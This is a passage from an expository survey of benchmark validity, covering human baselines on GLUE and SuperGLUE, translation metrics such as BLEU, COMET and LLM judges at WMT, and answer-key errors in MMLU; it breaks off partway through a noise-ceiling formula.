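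In January 2021, less than two years after SuperGLUE's release, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on it and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues quote this statement as an example of overreach. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023).

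They also cite results for ChatGPT, which had no training on the individual tasks. On COPA, a choice between two possible causes or effects, it scored 58.0. Guessing gives 50, and the leading systems, which had trained on the SuperGLUE tasks, scored about 99. So the score depended a good deal on training for the tasks and was a poor guide to which system could help people with the widest range of requests.

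### Who the humans were

Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers through the online platform Hybrid. For each task, a worker read short instructions, practised on 20 items and had to get 65% of them right to continue. The practice filtered out few people, since workers could look at the correct answers and change their own. The practice paid $7.60 an hour on average, and the main work paid $17. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

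Nangia and Bowman rightly called the result a conservative estimate. Linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 on CoLA, compared with 66.4 for the crowd workers. On QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same, the workers had an F1 score of 59.5 and BigBird had 72.7. The workers had seen 20 examples, while BigBird had seen 364,000, and Nangia and Bowman could not write concise instructions that matched the labels. When they gave BERT at most 500 training examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

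The human score of 87.1 is also probably higher than a typical worker would have scored alone, because a vote among five workers cancels out individual mistakes.

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took four human baselines from earlier papers and made the rest themselves. Tedeschi and colleagues worked out how each came about:

| Task | What the system decides | Stated hourly pay | Test items that people answered | Human score | Best score among the five leading systems |
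|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer to a yes/no question about a passage | $23.75 | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to a statement | $23.75 | 100 of 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | The likelier cause or effect | $23.75 | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a paragraph are true | none | all 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | The name missing from a statement about a news story | $3.60 | all 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
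| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | $17 | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | none | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | $23.75 | all 146 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Systems outscore humans by the most on MultiRC, where annotator pay is not stated, and ReCoRD, where annotators were paid $3.60 an hour. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered the human scores. The pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in many other ways and humans outscored the systems on WiC, where pay is also unknown. The human scores are also calculated differently. The WiC score is the average of individual annotators' scores, while most of the other tasks score the annotators' majority vote.

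The human baseline on BoolQ comes from a random sample of 100 items, 3% of those the systems answered. A sample this small gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. With 89 correct answers, the usual margin of error is about six points either way, which is larger than the systems' 3.4-point lead.

### When the key is wrong or debatable

Tedeschi and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. One MultiRC paragraph reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81. The key lists "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" as incorrect. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key lists "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it.

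Errors like these can lower human scores more than system scores, because a system trained on thousands of labelled examples may have learned the annotators' habits. In CB, for instance, the answer key usually treats a statement as false if the speaker says "I don't think" before it. A careful reader may reasonably object that someone who doesn't think a film exists hasn't established that there is none, and lose the point.

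Other items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. On such items, annotators give their own reading, while a trained system predicts the most common label. The system can therefore outscore every individual annotator by predicting the majority label more accurately, without understanding the sentence any better.

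Nangia and Bowman's data fit this explanation. When they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the gap between BERT and the human baseline grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. However, selecting items by human agreement biases the comparison in favour of people.

At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the answer key on three. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, and Tedeschi and colleagues don't offer one. They looked for errors mainly in tasks where human scores seemed suspiciously low. They conclude only that the evidence shows neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were better.

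### What to report about a human baseline

Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the number of participants, how they were recruited, trained and paid, their backgrounds, and each person's answers. Others can then calculate the best, worst and average human scores instead of relying on one figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes similar demands in its reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should describe the sample and recruitment, give human performance statistics, explain how they obtained the answers, and list differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a weak baseline can still satisfy it.

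Which people to test is harder to settle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world's population. They rate the difficulty of an item as

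L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would get it right and B is a base that they estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, an item that 1% of people can solve has a difficulty of 2. If the researchers had tested only university students and 30% of them had solved it, the same formula would give about 0.5.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate p from a known group's results and descriptions of both populations. They report low errors when the best version of this method predicts a full sample's results from a subgroup's. This gives the method some support, but nobody has checked the final step from the people who took the tests to everyone else.

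### Whether such suites are worth repairing

Even with a perfect human baseline, it would be unclear what the combined score measures. Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the world. It has a room for carrots, another for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. No theory of language understanding guided the choice of GLUE's tasks, and the suite barely covers pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation. It also mixes knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. They accept that a suite can show how well a model generalises across the tasks in it, but they see no point in adding more tasks because the suite, like the museum, would still be incomplete.

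Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test of validity. They say that researchers can test models only on concrete items, and so have to make the connection between those items and the ability they want to measure as strong as they can. Bowman and Dahl also narrow that ability to a specific task in a particular language variety and subject area.

This reply answers part of the objection. A finite sample can support general conclusions, as when pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand. But pollsters know which population they are sampling, and nobody has a list of all language tasks from which GLUE's nine could have been fairly sampled. The objection is therefore strong against claims about "general language understanding" and much weaker against claims about a narrower ability, such as answering questions on Wikipedia articles. For broader abilities, Raji and colleagues recommend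 error analysis and purpose-built sets of test items instead.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, object that most leaderboards rank models only by accuracy, although users also care about size, speed, energy use, fairness and how a model handles unusual input. Suppose that a very simple model gets 78% on a task, a somewhat better one 81% and the best, a large one, 92%. Many users would welcome a small model that gets 85%, but its developers would gain little on the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures on size, speed and energy use, and to let users decide how much each measure counts, so that each user in effect has a separate ranking.

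They acknowledge that developers built more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its language understanding as measured by such tests. Demand from users evidently provided some of the incentive that leaderboards lacked. Bowman and Dahl leave efficiency aside because their scientific aim is to find out whether a machine can understand text at all. The two positions are compatible as long as readers don't treat a ranking by accuracy as a guide to which model to use.

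Bowman and Dahl agree that benchmarking in the field is broken, but think that fixed test sets deserve repair. They object to the popular alternative of collecting items that an existing model gets wrong. This can remove skills that the model already has from the test, and a new model can then do well merely by making different mistakes. They propose four criteria instead:

- A higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task, across the full range of language that the task involves.
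- The labels should be correct, and the benchmark should remove ambiguous items or accept more than one answer.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter, a matter of statistical power.
- The benchmark should expose harmful social biases and should not reward them.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four. Fixing this would also be expensive. By their optimistic estimate, writing an inference item takes a minute and each label takes 45 seconds, so 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. They weighed this cost against the researchers' time and computing power wasted when nobody can measure progress.

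Money alone would not satisfy the fourth criterion. SuperGLUE already requires developers to run Winogender, a test of gender bias, before they can see their other results, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left out the Winogender score.

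## Machine translation: automatic metrics against human judgement

Every GLUE item has a label, so a program can score answers by comparing them with the labels. This doesn't work for translation, because a sentence has many good translations, and a good one may share few words with the benchmark's reference translation. Bilingual readers can judge quality, but they are slow and expensive, so since the early 2000s researchers have mostly relied on programs that approximate their judgement. A translation score is therefore valid only to the extent that the program agrees with human judges, who also disagree with one another.

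### Counting shared words

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced BLEU, the metric that dominated the field for many years. BLEU compares a system's output, the candidate, with one or more human translations, the references, by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

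Two adjustments stop systems from cheating. A candidate gets credit for an n-gram only as many times as the reference contains it, which is called clipping. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains the word twice, clipping reduces this to 2/7. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of candidates that are shorter than the reference, since a system could otherwise get high precision by translating only the easy words. The full formula is

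BLEU = BP × exp((1/N) Σ log pₙ), with BP = 1 if c > r and BP = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the candidate, r is the length of the reference, and N is the length of the longest n-grams counted, usually four words. The second factor is the geometric mean of the precisions. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is the seven-word sentence "the committee did not approve the plan", and only single words and pairs of adjacent words count (N = 2).

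| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee did approve the plan | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| approve the plan the committee did | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| the panel rejected the proposal | 2/5 | 0/4 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first candidate has the opposite meaning but loses little of its score. The second is scrambled but gets the same score, because the scrambling breaks up only a word pair that already didn't match the reference. The third is a reasonable paraphrase but scores zero, because it shares no word pair with the reference and a geometric mean is zero when any of its terms is zero.

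The example makes BLEU look worse than it would in normal use. With the usual N of 4, the first candidate would also get zero, since none of its four-word runs is in the reference. To avoid such zeros, researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note that BLEU was meant for large documents and several references, although evaluation of single sentences against a single reference had become very common. A second reference might well have contained "rejected the proposal". Over thousands of sentences, accidental mismatches also affect all systems about equally. But the effects of a system's habits do not even out, so a system that regularly drops "not" will lose very little, while one that rephrases freely will lose points on almost every sentence.

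### Whether BLEU agrees with people

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They cited a 2005 American government evaluation of Arabic-English translation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. They also found that BLEU underrated Systran, a system built on handwritten rules, compared with statistical systems. The statistical systems learned from example translations which phrases usually go together, and BLEU counts the phrases a translation shares with human reference translations.

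Many studies had found high correlations between BLEU and human ratings, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that such correlations depend heavily on which systems are compared, and especially on outliers. In an invented example, four good systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and metric scores of 31, 32, 29 and 30. The correlation is −0.6, so the metric tends to get their order wrong. Adding a fifth, terrible system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 10 raises the correlation to 0.98. It rises because the metric can tell the terrible system from the good ones, but the metric is no better than before at choosing among the good ones.

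Developers mostly want to know whether a gain of a given size would matter to human judges. Mathur and colleagues proposed setting a threshold and counting two kinds of error: gains that pass although people see no significant difference, and real differences that the threshold rejects. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for fourteen language pairs in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points gave 80% confidence that the BLEU difference was statistically significant, but the same confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly required a lead of 3.0 points. Researchers have often treated half a point as an advance, but even a lead of one point, though probably not a fluke of the test sentences, is weak evidence that readers would prefer the output.

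### Metrics that learn from ratings

Metrics that count matching words treat "rejected" and "did not approve" as unrelated. COMET, which researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, avoids this by using a language model. In the 2022 version, a multilingual model turns the source sentence, the candidate translation and the reference translation into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A second network combines the embeddings into one score. The developers train the whole system to produce scores close to human ratings of earlier translations. A related metric, CometKiwi, compares the candidate with the source without using a reference, an approach called quality estimation.

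A trained metric can recognise a paraphrase, but its scores depend on the human ratings it learned from. COMET was trained largely on ratings from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where research groups and companies translate the same new texts and organisers arrange for people to judge the results. If the raters miss errors or favour literal translations, the metric learns to do the same.

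### The claim of human parity

In 2018, it became clear how much human evaluation depends on the raters. That year, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, which defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of machine translations and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw the Chinese source and rated translations of single sentences from the WMT 2017 news test on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best systems met the definition.

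Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations in pairs, either as isolated sentences or as whole articles. The translators judged adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) with the source text in view, and fluency (whether it reads well) from the English alone.

| Quality | Unit | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
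|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole article | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole article | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The translators had no significant preference when they judged the adequacy of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but they preferred the human version when they read whole articles. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same organisation two names or use "she" for the wrong person, and readers can't notice these errors from one sentence. The fluency results differ from Microsoft's even for single sentences.

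Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set were translations of English news. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which makes it easier for a system to translate back into English. Toral and colleagues showed raters consecutive sentences for context and asked them to rank the human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, but not on text originally written in English. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did.

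Microsoft's measurement remains valid, because the crowd workers did give similar ratings to the system's translations and the human ones. But those ratings did not justify the claim of "human parity", which assumed that untrained raters, single sentences and partly translated sources would reveal the differences that matter. WMT has since switched to source texts originally written in the source language, and it now gives systems whole documents.

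### Asking experts to mark errors

On a scale from 0 to 100, each rater decides what a 70 means. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the rating with a count of errors. A professional translator highlights each faulty stretch of text, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels the error minor or major. A translation generally loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In the committee example, MQM would reverse BLEU's ranking. The candidate without "not" would score about −5 for a major mistranslation, while "The panel rejected the proposal" would lose nothing if the source supports it, or a point or two if "panel" is the wrong term.

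In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had expert translators re-evaluate leading systems from WMT 2020 using MQM, with access to full documents. In English-German, the earlier WMT ratings had placed one of the three human translations below several systems. The experts placed all three above every system and also ranked the systems in a different order. Some learned metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did. Studies that judged metrics by their agreement with crowd ratings may therefore have given good metrics lower scores in cases where the metrics were right and the crowd was wrong.

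MQM is slow, so WMT now mostly uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as minor or major without sorting them by type, then rate the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. On this scale, 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect.

Annotators using ESA can still score the same passages very differently. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between annotators' scores was 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for English to Chinese, which had 39 annotators. The Arabic correlation is probably high in large part because many outputs were in the wrong variety of Arabic, which is easy to agree on. With nearly 400 annotations per system, random disagreement largely averages out, so a ranking can be reliable even if individual scores are not.

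Averaging scores across annotators doesn't remove the habits they share. When a researcher with translation experience examined the English-Serbian annotations, she or he found that annotators had missed some plainly wrong words and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised output in the Latin alphabet, one of the two used for Serbian, with scores ranging from 90 to 10. The researcher annotated 40 documents again and also marked "rewards", passages that sounded especially natural. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the table, had the largest share of rewards, at 5.67% of its words. This was slightly more than the human translator had, although GemTrans also made many errors. Counting errors gives no credit for such passages, which may be one reason why literary texts, surprisingly, got the highest scores at WMT25.

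This better standard gives a different answer to the parity question than in 2018. In 2025 human translations reached the top group in only six of the fifteen language pairs that had them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 of 16 and equalled or beat the human translation in ten of those. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had reported human translations in the top group in seven of eleven pairs, though with other languages and easier texts. The main objections to the Microsoft study no longer apply, since the 2025 raters were mostly translators, linguists or other vetted bilingual speakers, and they judged translations of original texts in context. However, WMT's human translations are professional work without the rounds of revision that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. Leading models have matched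 ordinary professional translation for many languages, but not for others such as Icelandic, where the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's output. The developer writes a prompt that includes the source and the translation and asks for a score, a list of errors with their severity, or a choice between two translations. No training on ratings is necessary. At WMT25 the organisers gave twelve general-purpose models a fixed prompt modelled on the ESA instructions, with no examples and no reference. Grading without a reference is harder than the answer matching of Chandak and colleagues, where the judge has a correct answer to compare with.

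The best-known early study of such judges concerns chatbot answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which neither declared a tie. The experts agreed with one another on 81%. But the study also identified three biases:

- **Position.** When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%.
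- **Length.** They padded answers by rewording items in a list and adding them again, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and the Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
- **Own output.** Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher, and Claude about 25 points. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure that this was favouritism.

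Later work strengthened the evidence for the second and third biases. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) instructed the same GPT-4 model to be concise or wordy. Its win rate with an LLM judge ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured them.

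All of these judges are now several generations old, and the size of each bias has surely changed, but the precautions are easy to take. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, correct for length, and choose a judge from a different company than the systems under test. The WMT procedure avoids the position bias because the judge scores one translation at a time. It doesn't avoid the third bias, because several models both translated and judged.

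### How WMT tests the judges

Each year WMT also evaluates the metrics by comparing their scores with the human annotations. Each language pair has around 20 systems, which makes about 190 pairs of systems. The simplest measure is the share of these pairs in which the metric and the annotators prefer the same system, and guessing would give 0.5. WMT25 used soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain each preference is. A second measure checks whether the metric and the annotators agree on which translation of the same passage is better, and also counts correct ties.

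The organisers include two "sentinel" metrics, which are partial-input baselines like those for inference tests. One sees only the source and the other only the translation. If they do well, the evaluation has a shortcut. Lavie and colleagues report these averages over the fourteen language pairs with references:

| Judge | What it uses | Agreement on systems | Same, without systems likely tuned to metrics | Agreement on passages |
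|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM, no reference | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3) | LLM with reference | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3) | LLM, no reference | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | LLM, no reference | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Letter sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the reference | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
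| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings, with reference | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel | Source only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

Language models were best at judging which translation system is better. On single passages, however, GPT-4.1 did worse than chrF, which only counts character sequences shared with a reference translation, and about as well as a baseline that doesn't use the source text. This was partly because GPT-4.1 had no reference translation. When the judge built on o3 was given one, its agreement with human judgements of passages rose from 0.499 to 0.549.

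BLEU's lead over COMET contradicts the results of recent years. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that had probably been tuned to a metric, COMET only drew level. They cannot fully explain the result, but the 2025 texts were harder and came in longer passages, so there were fewer of them, and the languages were more varied. BLEU also depends on a good reference. In language pairs where annotators had ranked the human translation low, its agreement with people was 0.15 lower, while COMET's was about 0.04 lower. CometKiwi's result is the most worrying, since it could compare the translation with the source and still ranked systems less accurately than the sentinel that could not.

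*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that WMT's standard procedure for testing metrics favours those that emphasise adequacy over fluency. A large version of CometKiwi consistently beat a version of Google's metric MetricX under this procedure, but the order reversed when the researchers balanced the two qualities. Developers who choose a metric because it won such a test may not know that they are favouring adequacy.

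### Systems trained on their own judge

Metrics can be used to improve a system's translations as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a system produces several translations of a text, a metric scores them, and training makes the system more likely to produce translations like the high-scoring ones. In re-ranking, a trained system produces many candidate translations and outputs the one with the highest metric score. Both methods can improve translations, but they also push a system towards whatever the metric overrates, which is a direct example of Goodhart's law.

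In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published a ranking by automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use re-ranking. Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning on two judges, a large version of xCOMET (a relative of COMET that also marks errors) and GEMBA, a prompt for LLM judges. The automatic ranking used close relatives of both. The human results followed in November:

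| From English into | Automatic rank | Rank by human score | Its human score | Best other system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best entry in the category for small, open models in ten language pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher human score than it did in 14 of 16 pairs. Before the human results came out, The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* reported Tencent's finding that its Hunyuan models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet in most tests.

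Kocmi and colleagues suggest the training signal as a possible cause and point to similar shifts for other systems that used metrics in training or re-ranking. Nobody has trained the same system without the metrics, so the size of the effect is unknown. The training signal also can't explain all of the Arabic result, where several systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Quality estimation metrics usually have no information about which language the output should be in, but the annotators knew and scored such output near zero.

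Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could detect such failures, defined as passages with fewer than 10 ESA points. On a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, a second human annotator scored 98% for Egyptian Arabic and GPT-4.1 scored 84%. The source-only sentinel, which has no access to the translation, still scored 76%, because failures were so common that flagging every passage worked fairly well.

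### Changes in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obvious outliers. This would correct a weakness in the 2025 procedure, in which the organisers used automatic scores to help choose which systems people evaluated. The planned method is contrastive, meaning that evaluators judge multiple translations at once (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). Direct comparison should make it easier to distinguish between good systems.

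The references changed too. In the metrics task of WMT (2026), any references are machine translations that people have corrected or that a partly automatic process has selected and reviewed. This costs less than translation from scratch, but systems that resemble the one behind the reference will tend to score higher on a metric like BLEU. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that FACET, an automatic evaluator entered in the task, gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human judgements are needed to determine whether this gap reflects more polished translations or a bias towards text that began as machine output.

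Developers have moved to LLM judges. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. It therefore asked GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency separately, without a reference translation, and averaged the two scores. Cohere used the WMT26 texts, which came out after it had finished its own model, so that model can't have trained on them. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that open LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems more accurately than traditional neural metrics did. The WMT26 organisers evidently reached a similar view, since Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists their findings on metrics under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

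### Choosing a judge

BLEU is still useful to a team that changes one system step by step and wants to check whether it has broken something. The versions will share a style, so the bias against paraphrase affects them about equally. The team needs good reference translations, and gains of less than about three points are weak evidence of improvement. When the systems are of different kinds, such as a dedicated translation engine and a chatbot, BLEU doesn't separate quality from similarity to the reference.

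COMET and similar metrics tolerate paraphrase, but only a reader who knows how a system was built can interpret their scores. If the developers used a metric to train, re-rank or select their system, that metric's score is no longer independent evidence, and a closely related metric's score is hardly better. The same applies to LLM judges such as GEMBA, which was one of the training signals for Shy-hunyuan-MT. For systems not tuned in this way, a strong LLM judge is now the best automatic guide to which of two systems translates better, at least for widely spoken languages. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular paragraph is safe to publish. For languages with little training data, no automatic judge has been shown to be very reliable. The WMT25 organisers fell back on character matching for Bhojpuri and Maasai because they did not know whether their main metrics worked for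 those languages.

Claims of human parity, and decisions where a mistranslation could hurt someone, need evidence from professional translators who mark errors in whole documents. Even then, the result depends on how many translators took part, what they were told to penalise and how good the human translation used for comparison was. Expertise matters because people who don't check a fluent translation against the source tend to miss its mistakes. The same concern applies to untrained voters choosing between chatbots and, to a lesser degree, to maintainers reviewing code.

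## MMLU and harder exam tests: wrong answer keys and sensitivity to format

A multiple-choice exam is easier to score than a translation, because a program only has to compare the letter a model chooses with the answer key. Accurate scoring therefore depends on a correct key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known test of this kind, usually called MMLU.

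### An exam in 57 subjects

Models had little room left to improve on GLUE and SuperGLUE, so Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU to test knowledge that people have to study to acquire. University students collected 15,908 questions from free websites, including practice questions for American graduate school and medical licensing exams, questions for undergraduate courses, and quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press textbooks. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each.

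In one mathematics question, the model must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and choose from 75, 76, 22 and 23. The prompt contains up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question with its options lettered A to D, and finally the word "Answer:". The scoring program counts whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as the next piece of text as its answer. Because the model is not trained on the task, Hendrycks and colleagues regarded the score as a measure of what it had learned from general text.

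The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, while the three smaller versions were near the 25% expected from guessing. Crowd workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score on each original exam where they could find it, and otherwise made an educated guess. Later papers often treated 89.8% as the human level, though no person or group ever took MMLU and got that score. The original exams presumably had more accurate answer keys than MMLU, so real experts might have scored lower on MMLU.

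MMLU was cheap to run, covered far more subjects than earlier tests and produced a single score. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all reported MMLU scores when presenting their models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, included the test in its public leaderboard.

### Checking the answer key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked for each question's original source but decided for themselves whether to accept the source's answer. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each question as sound or as having one of five faults.

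| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't show |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | In an astronomy question, 10¹⁶ has become 1016 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | In a psychology question, the correct value 0.12 has become 0.42 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | A logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same |
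| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | Someone copied two statistics answers incorrectly from a practice-exam website |

Together these come to 6.49%. Many of the faults arose when the questions moved from a web page into the dataset. One item on logical fallacies consists only of a short argument: spoiled things can't be eaten, and Timothy is spoiled, so nobody can eat Timothy. The web page it came from included an instruction to choose the fallacy that best described each passage, but MMLU leaves it out. A clever reader could still infer the task from the options, so a good system may still get a faulty item right.

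Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions sampled, including 33 wrong answers in the key. But it has only 166 questions, so it accounts for about a tenth of the estimated faults in MMLU. Professional Law accounts for almost a third, since it has 1,534 questions and 18 of the 100 sampled were faulty, mostly because more than one option was defensible. With a sample that size, the 18% fault rate for law could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low. When three of the experts checked the same questions, they agreed perfectly about which logic questions were faulty, but much less about which Virology questions were.

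Gema and colleagues report large changes in rankings when only the sound questions count. They say Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, rose from 16th place to first in Virology. However, it was 16th in a long list of models and first among only ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to joint first. Even this means little, because the sample had only 43 sound Virology questions and the ten models all got between 37 and 40 of them right. One more correct answer was enough to move a model from fifth place to first.

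The correction had a much larger effect on the absolute Virology scores, which rose from 55–60% to 86–93%. The original scores badly underestimated how much these models knew about viruses. The evidence that faulty items distort comparisons on MMLU as a whole is weaker, because the corrected rankings cover only five subjects, all with many faults.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose that the answer key is wrong for a share w of the items. A system that always answers correctly will lose all of these, so the highest score it can expect is 1 − w. This is the noise ceiling. A real system's score S is

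S = (1 − w)a + wm

where a is its accuracy on the sound items and m is the share of the other items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Since a can't be more than 1, it follows that

m ≥ (S − (1 − w)) / w

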